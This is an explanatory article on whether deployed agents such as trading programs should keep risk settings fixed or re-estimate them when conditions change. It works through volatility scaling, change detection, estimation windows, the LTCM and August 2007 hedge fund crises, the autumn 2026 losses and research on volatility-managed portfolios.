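# Fixed or re-estimated risk settings in deployed agents when conditions change

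## Risk settings, regime changes and the two ways to respond

An agent is any system that acts repeatedly on its own, such as a trading program, an autopilot, or a language model that can use tools. Before deploying an agent, people give it settings that govern how much risk it may take and how uncertain it should be about its surroundings. These settings suit the conditions its designers had in mind, but conditions can change, as when a market turns volatile, an aircraft climbs into thinner air, or a robot rolls from dry concrete onto wet tile. The agent can then keep a fixed setting, which its designers chose in advance and leave alone during deployment, or use a re-estimated setting, which the agent or its operator recomputes as new data arrive.

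Fixed and re-estimated risk settings have both failed in practice, in finance, flight control and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward). A fixed setting becomes outdated when conditions change, while a re-estimated one lags behind the change, reacts to noise, and ends up at whatever value the recent data produce. Arguments about which is safer often get confused because people use "risk parameter" to mean three different things.

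### Three meanings of "risk parameter"

A risk attitude is how much risk the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, wants taken. It is a preference, not a fact about the world. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with two diners. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a dull one, and both put their chance of getting a table at the fashionable one at 50%. One takes the gamble, and the other goes to the dull restaurant, which takes reservations. More facts about table availability would not settle which diner is right, even if the difference between them is described as one in how much each values a sure thing.

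A risk estimate is the agent's belief about how variable or dangerous its surroundings are. New data can directly support or contradict it. A hard limit is a bound on exposure or action that applies regardless of the current risk estimate.

Suppose the owner of a trading program wants the account to swing by about 1% a day. That is the risk attitude. The program believes that the asset it trades has a daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns) of 1%, which is the risk estimate. And the owner forbids any position larger than twice the account's capital, which is the hard limit. All three enter one line of arithmetic:

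position = the smaller of (2 × capital) and (capital × target volatility ÷ estimated volatility)

When the estimate is 1%, the program holds a position equal to its capital. If the estimate falls to 0.25% during a quiet period, the division alone would allow a position of four times capital, but the limit caps it at two times.

A hospital delivery robot has the same three parts. The attitude is the hospital's willingness to accept rounds that take 10% longer if that halves the chance of a fall. The estimate is that the floor ahead is slippery. The limit is a maximum speed of 1.5 metres per second near people, whether the floor is dry or wet.

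The choice between fixing and updating can differ for each part because different evidence bears on each. A wet floor is evidence about friction but not about how the hospital trades time against falls, so a reason to revise the attitude has to come from the hospital. Such evidence is poor. In the research on eliciting risk preferences, Clatterbuck and colleagues found that people's hypothetical choices do not predict their real ones and that different methods give inconsistent results. They also leave open whose attitude should count. An agent that serves as a proxy for its user should copy the user's attitude, while an agent more like an off-the-shelf tool should have one that its developer sets or tightly constrains.

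Some researchers want an agent's risk attitude to change with its environment. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) gives the examples of an investor who becomes more conservative in a downturn and a robot that becomes more sensitive to risk on uncertain terrain. Part of the response in these examples needs no change of attitude. If estimated volatility triples, the arithmetic above already cuts the position to a third. A designer who also halves the target volatility because conditions are dangerous cuts it to a sixth, and has probably counted the same danger twice. A change of attitude does make sense for an investor who has lost half her savings and now wants less risk. The paper also bounds its algorithm's regret, which is the gap between the algorithm's cumulative loss and that of the best action at every step. With enough samples, the bound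 grows with the cube root of the sum of the total drift in the environment and the total drift in the risk level, so an agent that keeps changing its own risk level has a weaker guarantee.

The hard limit protects against errors in the estimate. If the program recomputed its cap from the same volatility estimate, an estimate that was too low would also loosen the cap, removing the protection when it was needed. Some clearing houses set floors under their margin requirements for the same reason. A limit can still become obsolete, for example when the hospital buys a heavier robot, but that is a reason for people to review it rather than for the robot to recompute it every morning.

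Handling risk and handling change are harder to separate in working algorithms than in theory. *Non-stationary Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Jin and Lavaei, 2023) studies agents with an explicit risk parameter, negative for cautious agents and positive for risk-seeking ones, in environments that change over time. If the designer knows in advance how much the environment will change in total, the two problems can be handled separately, because the agent discards its data on a schedule that does not depend on the risk parameter. If the designer does not know, the agent has to detect change itself, using tests on rewards that the risk parameter has already transformed, so its level of caution affects which changes it detects.

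### Regime change, VaR and CVaR

A regime change is a lasting shift in the process that generates what the agent observes. On the day it happens, it can look the same as an unlucky draw from the old process. If an asset's daily returns follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a volatility of 1%, a move of 3% or more in either direction happens about once in 370 trading days. If volatility is 3%, such a move happens about one day in three. A program cannot determine from a single 3% move whether volatility has risen, but it should wait if volatility is still 1% and cut the position if it is now 3%.

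Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that should be exceeded only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. For example, a program might face 100 equally likely outcomes tomorrow. In 95 of them, its largest loss is $20,000. In the other five, it loses $25,000, $30,000, $35,000, $40,000 and $170,000. The 95% VaR is $20,000, and the CVaR for the worst 5% is the average of the five large losses, $60,000. If the largest loss grew by $1 million, CVaR would rise to $260,000, but VaR would stay at $20,000 because it depends only on where the worst 5% begins.

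That sensitivity makes CVaR the more informative measure but also the harder one to estimate, since few observations fall in the tail. Wang and colleagues derive a bound on the error of the CVaR gradient (the direction in which the agent should adjust its decision) that is inversely proportional to the tail fraction and to the square root of the number of samples. Moving from the worst 5% of cases to the worst 1% therefore requires 25 times as many samples for the same guarantee, and an agent that has just entered a new regime has very few samples from it.

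### What each choice costs when volatility triples

The trading program from the earlier example has a target of 1%, an estimate of 1% and a position equal to its capital. The asset's daily volatility then jumps to 3% and stays there.

If the position is fixed, the program now carries three times the intended risk. Under normal returns its 95% one-day VaR used to be 1.6% of capital, a loss to exceed on one day in twenty. Losses now exceed that figure on about 29% of days, and the true VaR is 4.9%. Nothing in the program will ever correct this. (In the opposite case, where volatility drops to a third, a fixed position merely takes less risk than the owner wanted, which costs some return but seldom ruins anyone.)

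The alternative is to re-estimate volatility every day. A common method is the exponentially weighted average, which gives recent days more weight than old ones:

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (today's return)²

Variance is the square of volatility, so in percentage units the estimated variance starts at 1 and the true variance is now 9. The gap of 8 shrinks on average by 6% a day, so after n days the expected estimate is 9 − 8 × 0.94ⁿ. The table shows the square root of that figure and what happens to a program that resizes its position to match.

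| Trading days since the jump | Estimated volatility | Position, as a share of capital | Risk carried, relative to intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100% | 3.0 times |
| 1 | 1.2% | 82% | 2.5 times |
| 5 | 1.8% | 57% | 1.7 times |
| 11 | 2.2% | 45% | 1.3 times |
| 22 | 2.6% | 38% | 1.1 times |

These are typical values, and the results for any single run of returns would vary around them. The updating program does far better than the fixed one, but after a week of trading in the crisis it still carries 1.7 times the risk its owner asked for. Most of the benefit of updating therefore comes too late if the worst losses occur in the first days.

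Updating also costs money in calm markets. Suppose volatility never changed and the asset had one 3% day. The new variance is 0.94 + 0.06 × 9 = 1.48, and its square root is 1.2%. The table shows the same estimate for the first day of the real jump, so the program sells 18% of its position in either case. If volatility hasn't changed, the program buys back what it sold over the following weeks and pays trading costs in both directions.

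The estimate also lags after a 3% regime ends. Eleven days later, it is typically still about 2.2%, so the program keeps its positions small well into the recovery. Rules like this are procyclical, meaning they allow more risk in calm times and force cuts in bad ones. This strengthens the swing when many agents follow them at once.

### Why small changes are hard to notice

The weighted average drifts without any test for whether a regime has changed. An agent could instead keep its setting fixed until a statistical test signals a change, and statisticians have worked out how quickly such a test can detect one.

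*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces change detection to quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. The central difficulty is that detecting changes sooner means raising more false alarms. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the method now called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". For each new observation, the detector divides the observation's probability under the new distribution by its probability under the old one and takes the logarithm. It adds this score to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

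For a jump from 1% to 3%, a day with a 0.5% move scores about −1 and a day with a 3% move scores about +2.9. If the designer will tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 days on average, a threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9, is high enough. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) sets out this guarantee. If the total starts at zero, two 3% days in a row raise it to 5.8, and a third sets off the alarm.

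The average score per day after the change has a name, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions:

D = the average, under the new distribution, of ln(new probability density ÷ old probability density)

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, when false alarms are rare, the best achievable worst-case delay is roughly

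delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ D

and that Page's method attains it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the result to text from language models, gives the intuition: each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and the detector has to collect a fixed amount before it may stop.

For normal returns with mean zero, D is ½(r − 1 − ln r), where r is the new variance divided by the old. If volatility jumps from 1% to 3%, r is 9 and D is about 2.9, so the delay is 6.9 ÷ 2.9, or about 2.4 days. By then the weighted average has only just reached 1.5%. If volatility drifts from 1% to 1.2%, r is 1.44 and D is only 0.038, so the delay is about 180 days.

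That last figure is too pessimistic. Lorden's formula holds for a change of fixed size as false alarms become ever rarer, and it overstates the delay when the change is faint. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that an older approximation becomes exact as the change shrinks. For the drift to 1.2%, that approximation gives a delay of about 70 days. The delay is shorter because, when the change is faint, false evidence of it also builds up slowly, so a threshold of about 3.5, half the earlier one, is enough to keep false alarms 1,000 days apart. Seventy trading days is still more than three months, and a fixed position carries 20% too much risk throughout. That adds up to more excess risk than two or three days at triple the intended level.

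Real detectors will usually do worse than these figures. Calculating Page's score requires the distributions before and after the change, and a designer seldom knows in advance what the new distribution will be.

### How much of the past to use

An agent that re-estimates must choose an estimation window, the stretch of past data it uses to compute risk. Ten days after the jump from 1% to 3%, a plain average of squared returns over the last 20 days gives a volatility of about 2.2%, while one over the last 250 days gives about 1.15%. The short window reflects the jump sooner, but its estimates are noisier. In an unchanged market, the 20-day estimate is typically off by about 16%, and the 250-day estimate by less than 5%. The 0.94 average is closer to the short window, with a typical error of about 12%, so a reading of 1.2% from it is only weak evidence that volatility has risen from 1%.

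Even an agent that knows the date of a change can make its forecast worse by discarding all older data, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Data from before a break bias the forecast but also make it less noisy. Twenty days after the drift to 1.2%, a variance estimate from those 20 days alone has a typical error of about 0.46, against a true variance of 1.44. Adding the 40 days before the change lowers the typical error to 0.36. For the jump to 3%, adding the same 40 days raises it from 2.8 to 5.4. The right window therefore depends on the size of the change, which the agent is still trying to learn.

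Several recent methods use the data to choose the window length. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) recommends the longest window whose estimate still performs acceptably on every shorter, more recent window. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) applies this idea to financial risk. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) estimates the error from stale data as any disagreement between windows too large for noise to explain, adds the error from noise, and picks the window with the smallest sum.

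These methods all update some settings using others that stay fixed, such as the thresholds that define "acceptably" or "too large for noise". The weighted average also has a fixed setting. In arch, a Python library for volatility models, the 0.94 is a default that stays fixed unless the user asks the software to estimate it. So an agent that "updates its risk settings" nearly always updates only some of them, using a rule whose numbers somebody chose earlier.

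An opponent can exploit both fixed and re-estimated settings. They can learn a fixed rule by watching it and then act where it is wrong, for instance by trading against a program that must sell at a known loss. They can also manipulate an updating rule by supplying the data it learns from, which is known as poisoning. For example, a few weeks of artificially quiet prices would halve the trading program's volatility estimate and double its position, up to the hard limit. A change detector is vulnerable to both attacks because its tolerance for false alarms is itself a fixed number that an opponent can discover. Ramtin and colleagues analysed an adversary who knows that number and keeps the change just small enough to make the detection delay grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, rather than to its logarithm as it otherwise would. In their examples with normal distributions,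 the total disturbance that the adversary can inject before detection grows with the square root of that time, so making false alarms 100 times rarer lets through about ten times as much disturbance.

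## Hedge funds in 1998 and August 2007

Hedge funds are private investment pools for institutions and wealthy people, and many trade with borrowed money. Unlike the trading program in the earlier examples, a large hedge fund often cannot resize its position at will at the market price. Its own sales push prices down, and its lenders may ask for more collateral just as other funds with the same holdings are selling. These constraints determined what happened to Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998 and to a group of computer-driven stock funds in August 2007.

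### LTCM's leverage and risk model

LTCM, founded in 1994, looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices had drifted apart. It bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one short, which means borrowing an asset, selling it, and buying it back later. The trade makes money if the prices converge, whether the market rises or falls. MacKenzie recounts in *Arbitrage* that the fund's managers included the finance theorists Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes.

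Most of what outsiders know about LTCM's internal settings is second-hand. *LTCM Speaks* (Kolman, 2007) relied on people who had heard the partners explain themselves in private presentations after the collapse. By this account, LTCM hoped to earn about 1% on its assets and to multiply that return through leverage, holding assets worth 25 times its capital. Early in 1998, its managers aimed for daily swings in profit and loss of about $45 million, or roughly 1% of capital. If the fund lost 10% in a month, it had to be ready to cut its risk by an equivalent amount. The risk target was therefore a fixed share of capital, and the dollar amount was supposed to shrink with the fund.

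In practice LTCM had already moved the other way. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, found that the fund returned $2.7 billion to investors at the end of 1997. That reduced its capital by 36%, to $4.8 billion, but LTCM apparently kept its positions as large as before. Holding the same positions with 36% less capital means taking 56% more risk per dollar of capital. At the end of August 1998 the fund's assets exceeded $125 billion, more than 25 times even its January capital, and it also held derivatives with a face value of more than $1.4 trillion.

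Individual banks capped their own dealings with LTCM, but according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, only the fund's managers limited its overall size and leverage, using their own risk models to decide how much was safe.

Those models estimated that a 50% loss would take 10³⁰ days to occur, or a billion days (about 2.7 million years) with more conservative methods. The fund lost more than half its capital in the first eight months of 1998. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, attributes the underestimate to LTCM's reliance on short-term history and its concentration in one kind of risk. He also criticises its use of one covariance matrix, the table of estimated volatilities and correlations, both to choose positions and to measure their risk. A program that searches such a table for safe-looking trades will pick some that look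 safe only because of an estimation error, and checking them against the same table cannot reveal that error.

Pair trades are especially exposed to this problem. If two bonds each have volatility σ and their correlation is ρ, a trade that buys one and shorts an equal amount of the other has

volatility of the pair = σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

A trade that buys one bond and shorts an equal amount of another, each with volatility σ, has a volatility of 0.14σ if their correlation is 0.99. If the correlation drops to 0.91, the trade's volatility rises to 0.42σ, making it three times as risky even though neither bond has become more volatile. In 1998, the gaps between many such pairs widened at the same time across many countries, so LTCM's diversification across global markets gave it much less protection than its models implied.

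### Why LTCM did not cut in time

After LTCM lost 16% in May and June 1998, its partners set out to reduce the fund's daily swings from $45 million to about $34 million, according to Kolman's account. They sold the positions that looked least attractive, which tended to be the easiest to sell, instead of trimming every position. This left the fund with illiquid trades that had higher expected returns. The model, which ignored liquidity, now forecast daily swings of about $35 million, but the actual swings soon reached $100 million and more. The managers had correctly lowered their risk target but relied on a bad estimate of the risk, and the fund ended up with more than twice the risk per dollar of capital that it had originally intended.

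On 17 August Russia announced a restructuring of its bond payments, and investors everywhere moved into the safest assets. On 21 August the gap between swap rates and US Treasury yields, on which LTCM had large bets, moved by 21 hundredths of a percentage point. It had never before moved by more than two or three hundredths in two days. LTCM lost $550 million that day, nearly 16 times the forecast standard deviation of $35 million and 5.5 times the $100 million that the fund had recently been experiencing. Even a loss of 5.5 standard deviations would be extremely rare under a normal distribution. A quicker update of the estimate would have warned the managers but still understated the danger.

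By the end of August, LTCM had $2.3 billion in capital and $125 billion in assets, so its leverage was about 54. (Kolman gives 43, based on a rounder figure of $100 billion in debt.) To bring leverage back to 25, the fund would have had to sell more than $67 billion of assets in markets that buyers had left. Some of its futures positions made up well over 10% of all outstanding contracts.

The partners also did not want to sell, because they still expected prices to converge. They kept the core trades and tried to raise $1.5 billion of new capital. To do that they had to show potential investors their positions, and once rivals knew what LTCM would eventually have to sell, they could profit by selling first and buying back at a lower price. "All of a sudden they were liquidating our positions", the partner Richard Leahy told the journalist Michael Lewis. LTCM's partners had an interest in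 blaming competitors, but competitors did have an incentive to sell first.

On 21 September LTCM had less than $1 billion of capital and more than $100 billion of assets. Its main broker, Bear Stearns, had demanded extra collateral, and other trading partners were asking for as much as they could get. Two days later, in talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen firms agreed to invest $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. A default looked worse to them, as LTCM estimated that it would cost its 17 largest trading partners between $3 billion and $5 billion in total. Tepper and Borowiecki (2014) later found that a forced liquidation threatened to destabilise some markets, particularly those for bank funding and stock volatility.

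According to Kolman, the portfolio recovered well enough after the rescue for the new owners to expect their money back early. That suggests the partners were at least partly right about the trades, and that their capital ran out before prices converged. In hindsight, the partners thought the fund would still have failed with positions half as large, but might have survived with core positions a quarter as large.

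### A simulated fund in August 2007

From 7 to 9 August 2007, several of the most successful quantitative stock funds suffered record losses while the wider stock market was, at first, calm. Since the funds kept their positions secret, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type on actual stock prices. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better:

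weight of a stock today = −(its return yesterday − the average return yesterday) ÷ number of stocks

A stock that beat the average by 3% therefore gets a short position three times as large as one that beat it by 1%. The weights sum to zero, so a general rise or fall in the market has little effect. The strategy earns money when yesterday's moves partly reverse and loses money when they continue, as happens when somebody sells the same stocks day after day, so its losses are a useful sign of large liquidations.

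The strategy's average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998, 0.15% in 2006 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. These figures leave out trading costs, so no fund could have earned the early returns, but the decline matches what managers of such funds reported. Khandani and Lo attribute it to more competition, better trading technology and calmer markets.

A fund can offset shrinking returns by borrowing more. For this kind of fund, leverage means long plus short positions divided by capital, and the simplest version of the strategy has a leverage of 2. To earn the 1998 average in a later year, it needs

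leverage = 2 × (average return in 1998) ÷ (average return in that year)

which comes to 7.8 for 2006 and 9.0 for 2007. Khandani and Lo assumed 8 for their simulation of August 2007, which multiplies every return by four.

| Date in August 2007 | Return at leverage 2 | Return at leverage 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
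| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Sum for the week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

At a leverage of 2, a fund had three bad days in an otherwise ordinary week. At 8, it lost about a quarter of its capital before the rebound. A fund that had raised its leverage in this way had updated a risk setting procyclically, borrowing more as markets grew calmer. LTCM also raised its leverage when it returned capital to investors in 1997. It told them that opportunities in its main market had shrunk, then held the same positions with less capital.

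The losses that week were far outside the range predicted by risk models calibrated on the calm years. The strategy's daily volatility in 2006 was 0.52%, so the loss on 8 August was more than five standard deviations. David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" in the bank's own funds.

### How one forced sale leads to others

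Khandani and Lo explain the week with what they call the unwind hypothesis. Some fund or bank trading desk, perhaps facing losses on mortgage investments and a demand for collateral, quickly closed a large stock portfolio. It sold the stocks it owned, which pushed their prices down, and bought back the ones it had shorted, which pushed those prices up. Any fund with similar positions lost on both sides. Funds often did have similar positions, because they searched the same historical data for patterns and used the same commercial risk software. (Trading agents built on a single language model could overlap for a comparable reason.)

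Suppose one of these other funds starts 7 August with $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions, half long and half short. After losing 16% in two days, it has $84 million of capital, and its leverage has risen from 8 to about 9.5. To get back to 8, it has to close about $128 million of positions, even if its view of market risk has not changed. Over the two days, the exponentially weighted volatility estimate from the earlier example rises from 0.52% to 0.89%. If the fund also scales its positions inversely to that estimate, it should hold only $392 million and must close $408 million, more than three times as much as without re-estimating risk.

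Those trades move prices further against everyone else with similar positions, raising their losses and volatility estimates. The process stops when the funds have finished cutting their positions or when buyers with spare capital notice that prices are out of line. Khandani and Lo think that either or both could explain the rebound on 10 August. Those who bought on the evening of 9 August profited because leverage limits or lenders had forced others to sell.

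The evidence for this story is indirect. The simulated returns come from real prices, and the S&P 500, a major US stock index, rose on both 7 and 8 August, so a general market fall cannot explain the first losses. The worst losses came in mid-sized stocks, where such funds had most reason to trade, and the sharp reversal is typical of trades made to raise cash rather than in response to news. But the first seller's identity and motives and the sales by other funds are inferences. The leverage of 8 is also inferred, from what a fund would have needed to keep its returns up. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative and warn readers to be sceptical.

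In a second paper with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to date the events more precisely. They simulated portfolios built on five well-known stock-picking measures and a simple market-making strategy. The results suggest that funds gradually closed positions from July onwards, followed by a burst of selling on 1 August between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell seem to have withdrawn capital, which made each sale move prices more. The paper still describes these conclusions as speculative.

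Economists had already debated whether a similar spiral occurred in 1998. According to one popular account, rising volatility increased banks' value at risk, their capital rules forced them to sell, and the sales raised volatility again. Jorion tested the claim about capital rules in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* and rejected it. The rules required banks to use at least a year of data and average the result over 60 trading days. For a fixed position in US stocks, the capital charge peaked only at the end of November 1998, after the crisis was over. The daily trading results of six large US banks also had an average correlation of only 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they all held the same positions.

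This evidence shows that one slow-moving rule was not to blame. It doesn't cover hedge funds, which were not subject to the rules, and Jorion describes how a fund with a fixed leverage ratio has to sell after a loss. A fund with $100 of its own money and $200 of stock has only $60 of its own money left if the stock falls by 20%, and it must sell $40 of stock to restore a ratio of two. So the speed of the risk estimate matters for forced selling, but leverage can cause forced selling without any estimate.

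### Holding or cutting

The table uses Khandani and Lo's daily returns to compare what different responses would have cost a fund in August 2007. It assumes leverage of 8 at the start of 6 August and ignores trading costs. The volatility-scaling row uses the 0.94 average, starting from the 2006 volatility of 0.52% and updating after each day's trading from 7 August.

| Response | Change in capital by the close on 9 August | Change in capital by the close on 10 August |
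|---|---|---|
| Keep the dollar size of positions fixed | −25.4% | −1.7% |
| Keep leverage fixed at 8 | −23.6% | −5.5% |
| Scale positions by estimated volatility | −18.4% | −9.4% |
| Halve leverage at the close on 8 August | −18.7% | −9.0% |
| Close everything at the end of 8 August | −13.7% | −13.7% |
| Close everything at the end of 9 August | −23.6% | −23.6% |

The more of its position a fund kept, the better its week ended. Volatility scaling reduced the loss at the worst moment by about five percentage points, but it left the fund with less than half its normal position for the rebound. If 10 August had been another day like the 9th, the fund with fixed leverage would have been down 32%, against 23% for the one that scaled. One week is too little evidence to judge whether such scaling is worthwhile, which requires statistical tests over many years.

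Keeping dollar positions unchanged gave the best result in the table but was also the hardest to carry out. By the evening of 9 August, a fund that did so would have had a leverage of nearly 11, which its lenders might well have refused to finance. LTCM also held trades that it expected to recover, but the recovery took months instead of a day, and by then the trades belonged mostly to the firms that had rescued it. In both crises, whether a fund could hold its positions depended heavily on the leverage it had chosen before the shock. A fund with a leverage of 2 could have held its positions through August 2007 with a loss of under 7%.

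### What the funds could have known

LTCM had several warnings before August 1998. It knew how large its positions were compared with daily trading in some markets. It also knew that the investment bank Salomon Brothers was closing a trading business with similar positions, though it expected others to buy what Salomon sold. There was also a precedent from 1994, when, as Kolman points out, investors who had lost money on less liquid government bonds sold German ones, which were easy to sell. LTCM could have based a stress test on that episode without forecasting the Russian default. The partners argued that nothing in the historical data could have prepared them, which is fair for the size and timing of the losses but not for the possibility that everyone would want to sell at once.

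The funds of 2007 had less information. They could see that their returns had shrunk, that their own borrowing had grown, and that large amounts of money were flowing into similar strategies. They could not see other funds' positions, or which funds were in trouble elsewhere. Their strategy's past performance would have reassured them, since the simulated stock strategy gained 1.04% on 21 August 1998, the day LTCM lost $550 million. Some of the portfolios in Khandani and Lo's second paper declined steadily through July 2007, but the decline looked unremarkable until the events of August.

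The 1.16% loss on 7 August was little warning. It was about 2.5 standard deviations below the 2006 average, which under normal returns happens about once in 170 days. The next day's loss ruled out the old calm regime, but it did not show whether the strategy had stopped working or somebody was selling in a hurry. The calm in the stock index favoured the second explanation, which an investment-bank analyst proposed in a note first released on 9 August, according to Khandani and Lo's follow-up. Even a fund that believed this could not know how much selling was left. Khandani and Lo first assumed that the professionals involved knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even those people may not have understood the wider situation.

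### The hedge-fund losses of autumn 2026

Hedge funds again lost money and cut their risk together in October and November 2026. The best figures come from banks that lend to the funds and handle their trades, such as Goldman Sachs. Its data, reported in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*, show that in October funds picking stocks by judgement lost 3.5% and systematic funds 3.6%. It was the first month since the bank began tracking them in 2016 in which both groups lost more than 3%. Net leverage, which counts long positions minus short ones relative to capital, fell by 4.2 percentage points to 73.4%. Sales of existing holdings outnumbered new short sales by four to one, so the funds were mostly reducing old bets rather than making new ones against the market.

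The losses were uneven. Balyasny lost 3.4% in October and the AI-focused Value Aligned Research Advisors lost 33%, while Citadel's main fund gained 1.7% and Quantedge gained 7.2%, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*. In the week to 20 November, hedge funds lost more than 3% on average, their worst week since April 2025, and were down an average of 4% for the month. By then, funds that buy and short stocks had cut their net exposure close to its lowest level since before the Covid-19 pandemic. These figures come from JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, as reported in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*.

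The data show crowded technology positions, losses at many funds, and cuts in exposure at about the same time, but not that one fund's forced sale caused the losses that made another fund sell, as the unwind hypothesis requires. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 10% and Nvidia fell 23% in the week to 20 November, amid doubts about the value and future profits of AI companies. A fund that owned those shares would have lost money even if no other fund had sold. In August 2007 the first losses came while the stock index was rising, so a forced sale was the more natural explanation.

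According to the October figures, funds also bought healthcare and property shares while selling technology, which Hedgeweek describes as selective rotation rather than indiscriminate selling. The coverage says market participants feared that forced liquidation could come next. JPMorgan's analysts similarly warned that more cuts could follow because funds still held more risk than is usual at the bottom of a severe sell-off. Establishing whether the 2007 mechanism was at work would require a reconstruction like Khandani and Lo's, with a market-neutral portfolio and records of individual trades.

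## Risk estimated from recent market data: volatility scaling, the Swiss franc and margin floors

In August 2007, scaling positions by estimated volatility reduced a fund's worst losses but left it with little exposure during the rebound. Economists who have tested this on up to 90 years of returns disagree about whether it improves returns for the risk taken, but there is better evidence that it steadies risk. These rules all assume that recent prices show how risky an asset is. That assumption failed for the Swiss franc in January 2015. European rules for clearing houses now limit how far a risk estimate can fall in calm markets.

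### The volatility-managed portfolio

Moreira and Muir (2016), in *Volatility Managed Portfolios*, studied the US stock market from 1926 to 2015, along with several well-known trading strategies. Each month, their investor sets

exposure = c ÷ (variance of daily returns in the previous month)

where the constant c fixes the average level of risk. They chose c so that the scaled portfolio had the same volatility over the whole period as the original.

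The trading program in the earlier examples divided by volatility, which aims to keep risk constant. This rule divides by variance. If volatility triples, it cuts the position to a ninth, so the investor takes only a third of her usual risk. The deeper cut comes from a standard model of an investor who likes a high average return μ and dislikes variance σ². She picks the exposure w that maximises

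w × μ − (γ ÷ 2) × w² × σ²

where γ measures her aversion to risk. The answer is w = μ ÷ (γ × σ²). Her risk attitude, γ, never changes. But if μ stays the same when volatility rises, each unit of risk earns less, and she should take fewer units. If μ rose in proportion to variance, she should leave her exposure alone. The case for the rule therefore depends on whether investors earn more in volatile months.

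Moreira and Muir found that investors earn little more, if anything, for holding shares when volatility is high. One month's volatility predicted the next month's volatility well but its average return poorly. For the whole market, scaling holdings down after volatile months and up after calm ones raised the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility, by about 25%. A dollar invested in 1926 grew to about $20,000 by 2015 with scaling and $4,000 without it. An investor following the rule would have sold almost all their shares in autumn 2008 and bought them back as volatility subsided.

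The rule also borrows heavily in calm markets. Its median exposure was close to 1, but in the calmest 1% of months it held stock worth at least 6.4 times the investor's capital. A hard limit on exposure prevents this. When Moreira and Muir capped exposure at 1.5 or even 1, the Sharpe ratio stayed about the same, though the total return fell because the investor held less stock on average.

### What an investor could have earned at the time

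*On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios* (Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to 103 stock strategies. The scaled version had the higher Sharpe ratio in 53 of them and the original in 50. Only eight of the improvements were statistically significant, mostly among momentum strategies, which buy recent winners and short recent losers. Scaling raised the Sharpe ratio of the standard momentum strategy from 0.48 to 0.99. For the market as a whole, the ratio rose from 0.42 to 0.51, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

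They also estimated that 66 of the 103 strategies would improve if volatility persisted from month to month but had no connection with average returns. They found only 53 improvements, so across this wider set of strategies investors did tend to earn somewhat more after volatile months, which weakens the argument for cutting exposure so deeply.

How can this fit with Moreira and Muir's results? Much of their evidence concerned alpha, the part of a portfolio's average return that its exposure to another portfolio does not explain. In Cederburg and colleagues' data, the scaled market portfolio earned 9.55% a year above the risk-free rate and the original earned 7.80%. The scaled portfolio moved by 0.63% on average for each 1% move in the original, so

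alpha = 9.55% − 0.63 × 7.80% ≈ 4.6%

A scaled portfolio can have a positive alpha without having a higher Sharpe ratio than the original. If the scaled portfolio had earned only 5%, its alpha would still have been slightly positive, but its Sharpe ratio would have been 0.27, far below the original's 0.42. A positive alpha does show that some mixture of the two portfolios has a higher Sharpe ratio than the original alone. For the market, the best mixture was 72% scaled and 28% original, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.53, but an investor could only have known those percentages in hindsight.

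Cederburg and colleagues therefore simulated an investor who estimates the best mixture from ten years of data, then re-estimates it each month with the new month included. For the market, this investor had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.46 for one who used only the original portfolio. Scaling had worked very well in the first ten years of the sample, around the Great Depression. The investor kept favouring it because of that record, even though the scaled portfolio did worse than the original afterwards.

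Access to the scaled version lowered the investor's certainty-equivalent return, the guaranteed return she would accept in exchange for the risky one, for 72 of the 103 strategies. When she estimated the mixture from a moving window instead of from all past data, that number rose to 86.

This criticism applies to one way of using the rule. An investor who only holds the scaled portfolio does not have to estimate a mixture, and the constant c has no effect on her Sharpe ratio. The relevant result for her is the near-even split of 53 to 50. Scaling did no systematic harm, but it brought no reliable gain outside momentum and a few other strategies.

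### Later tests

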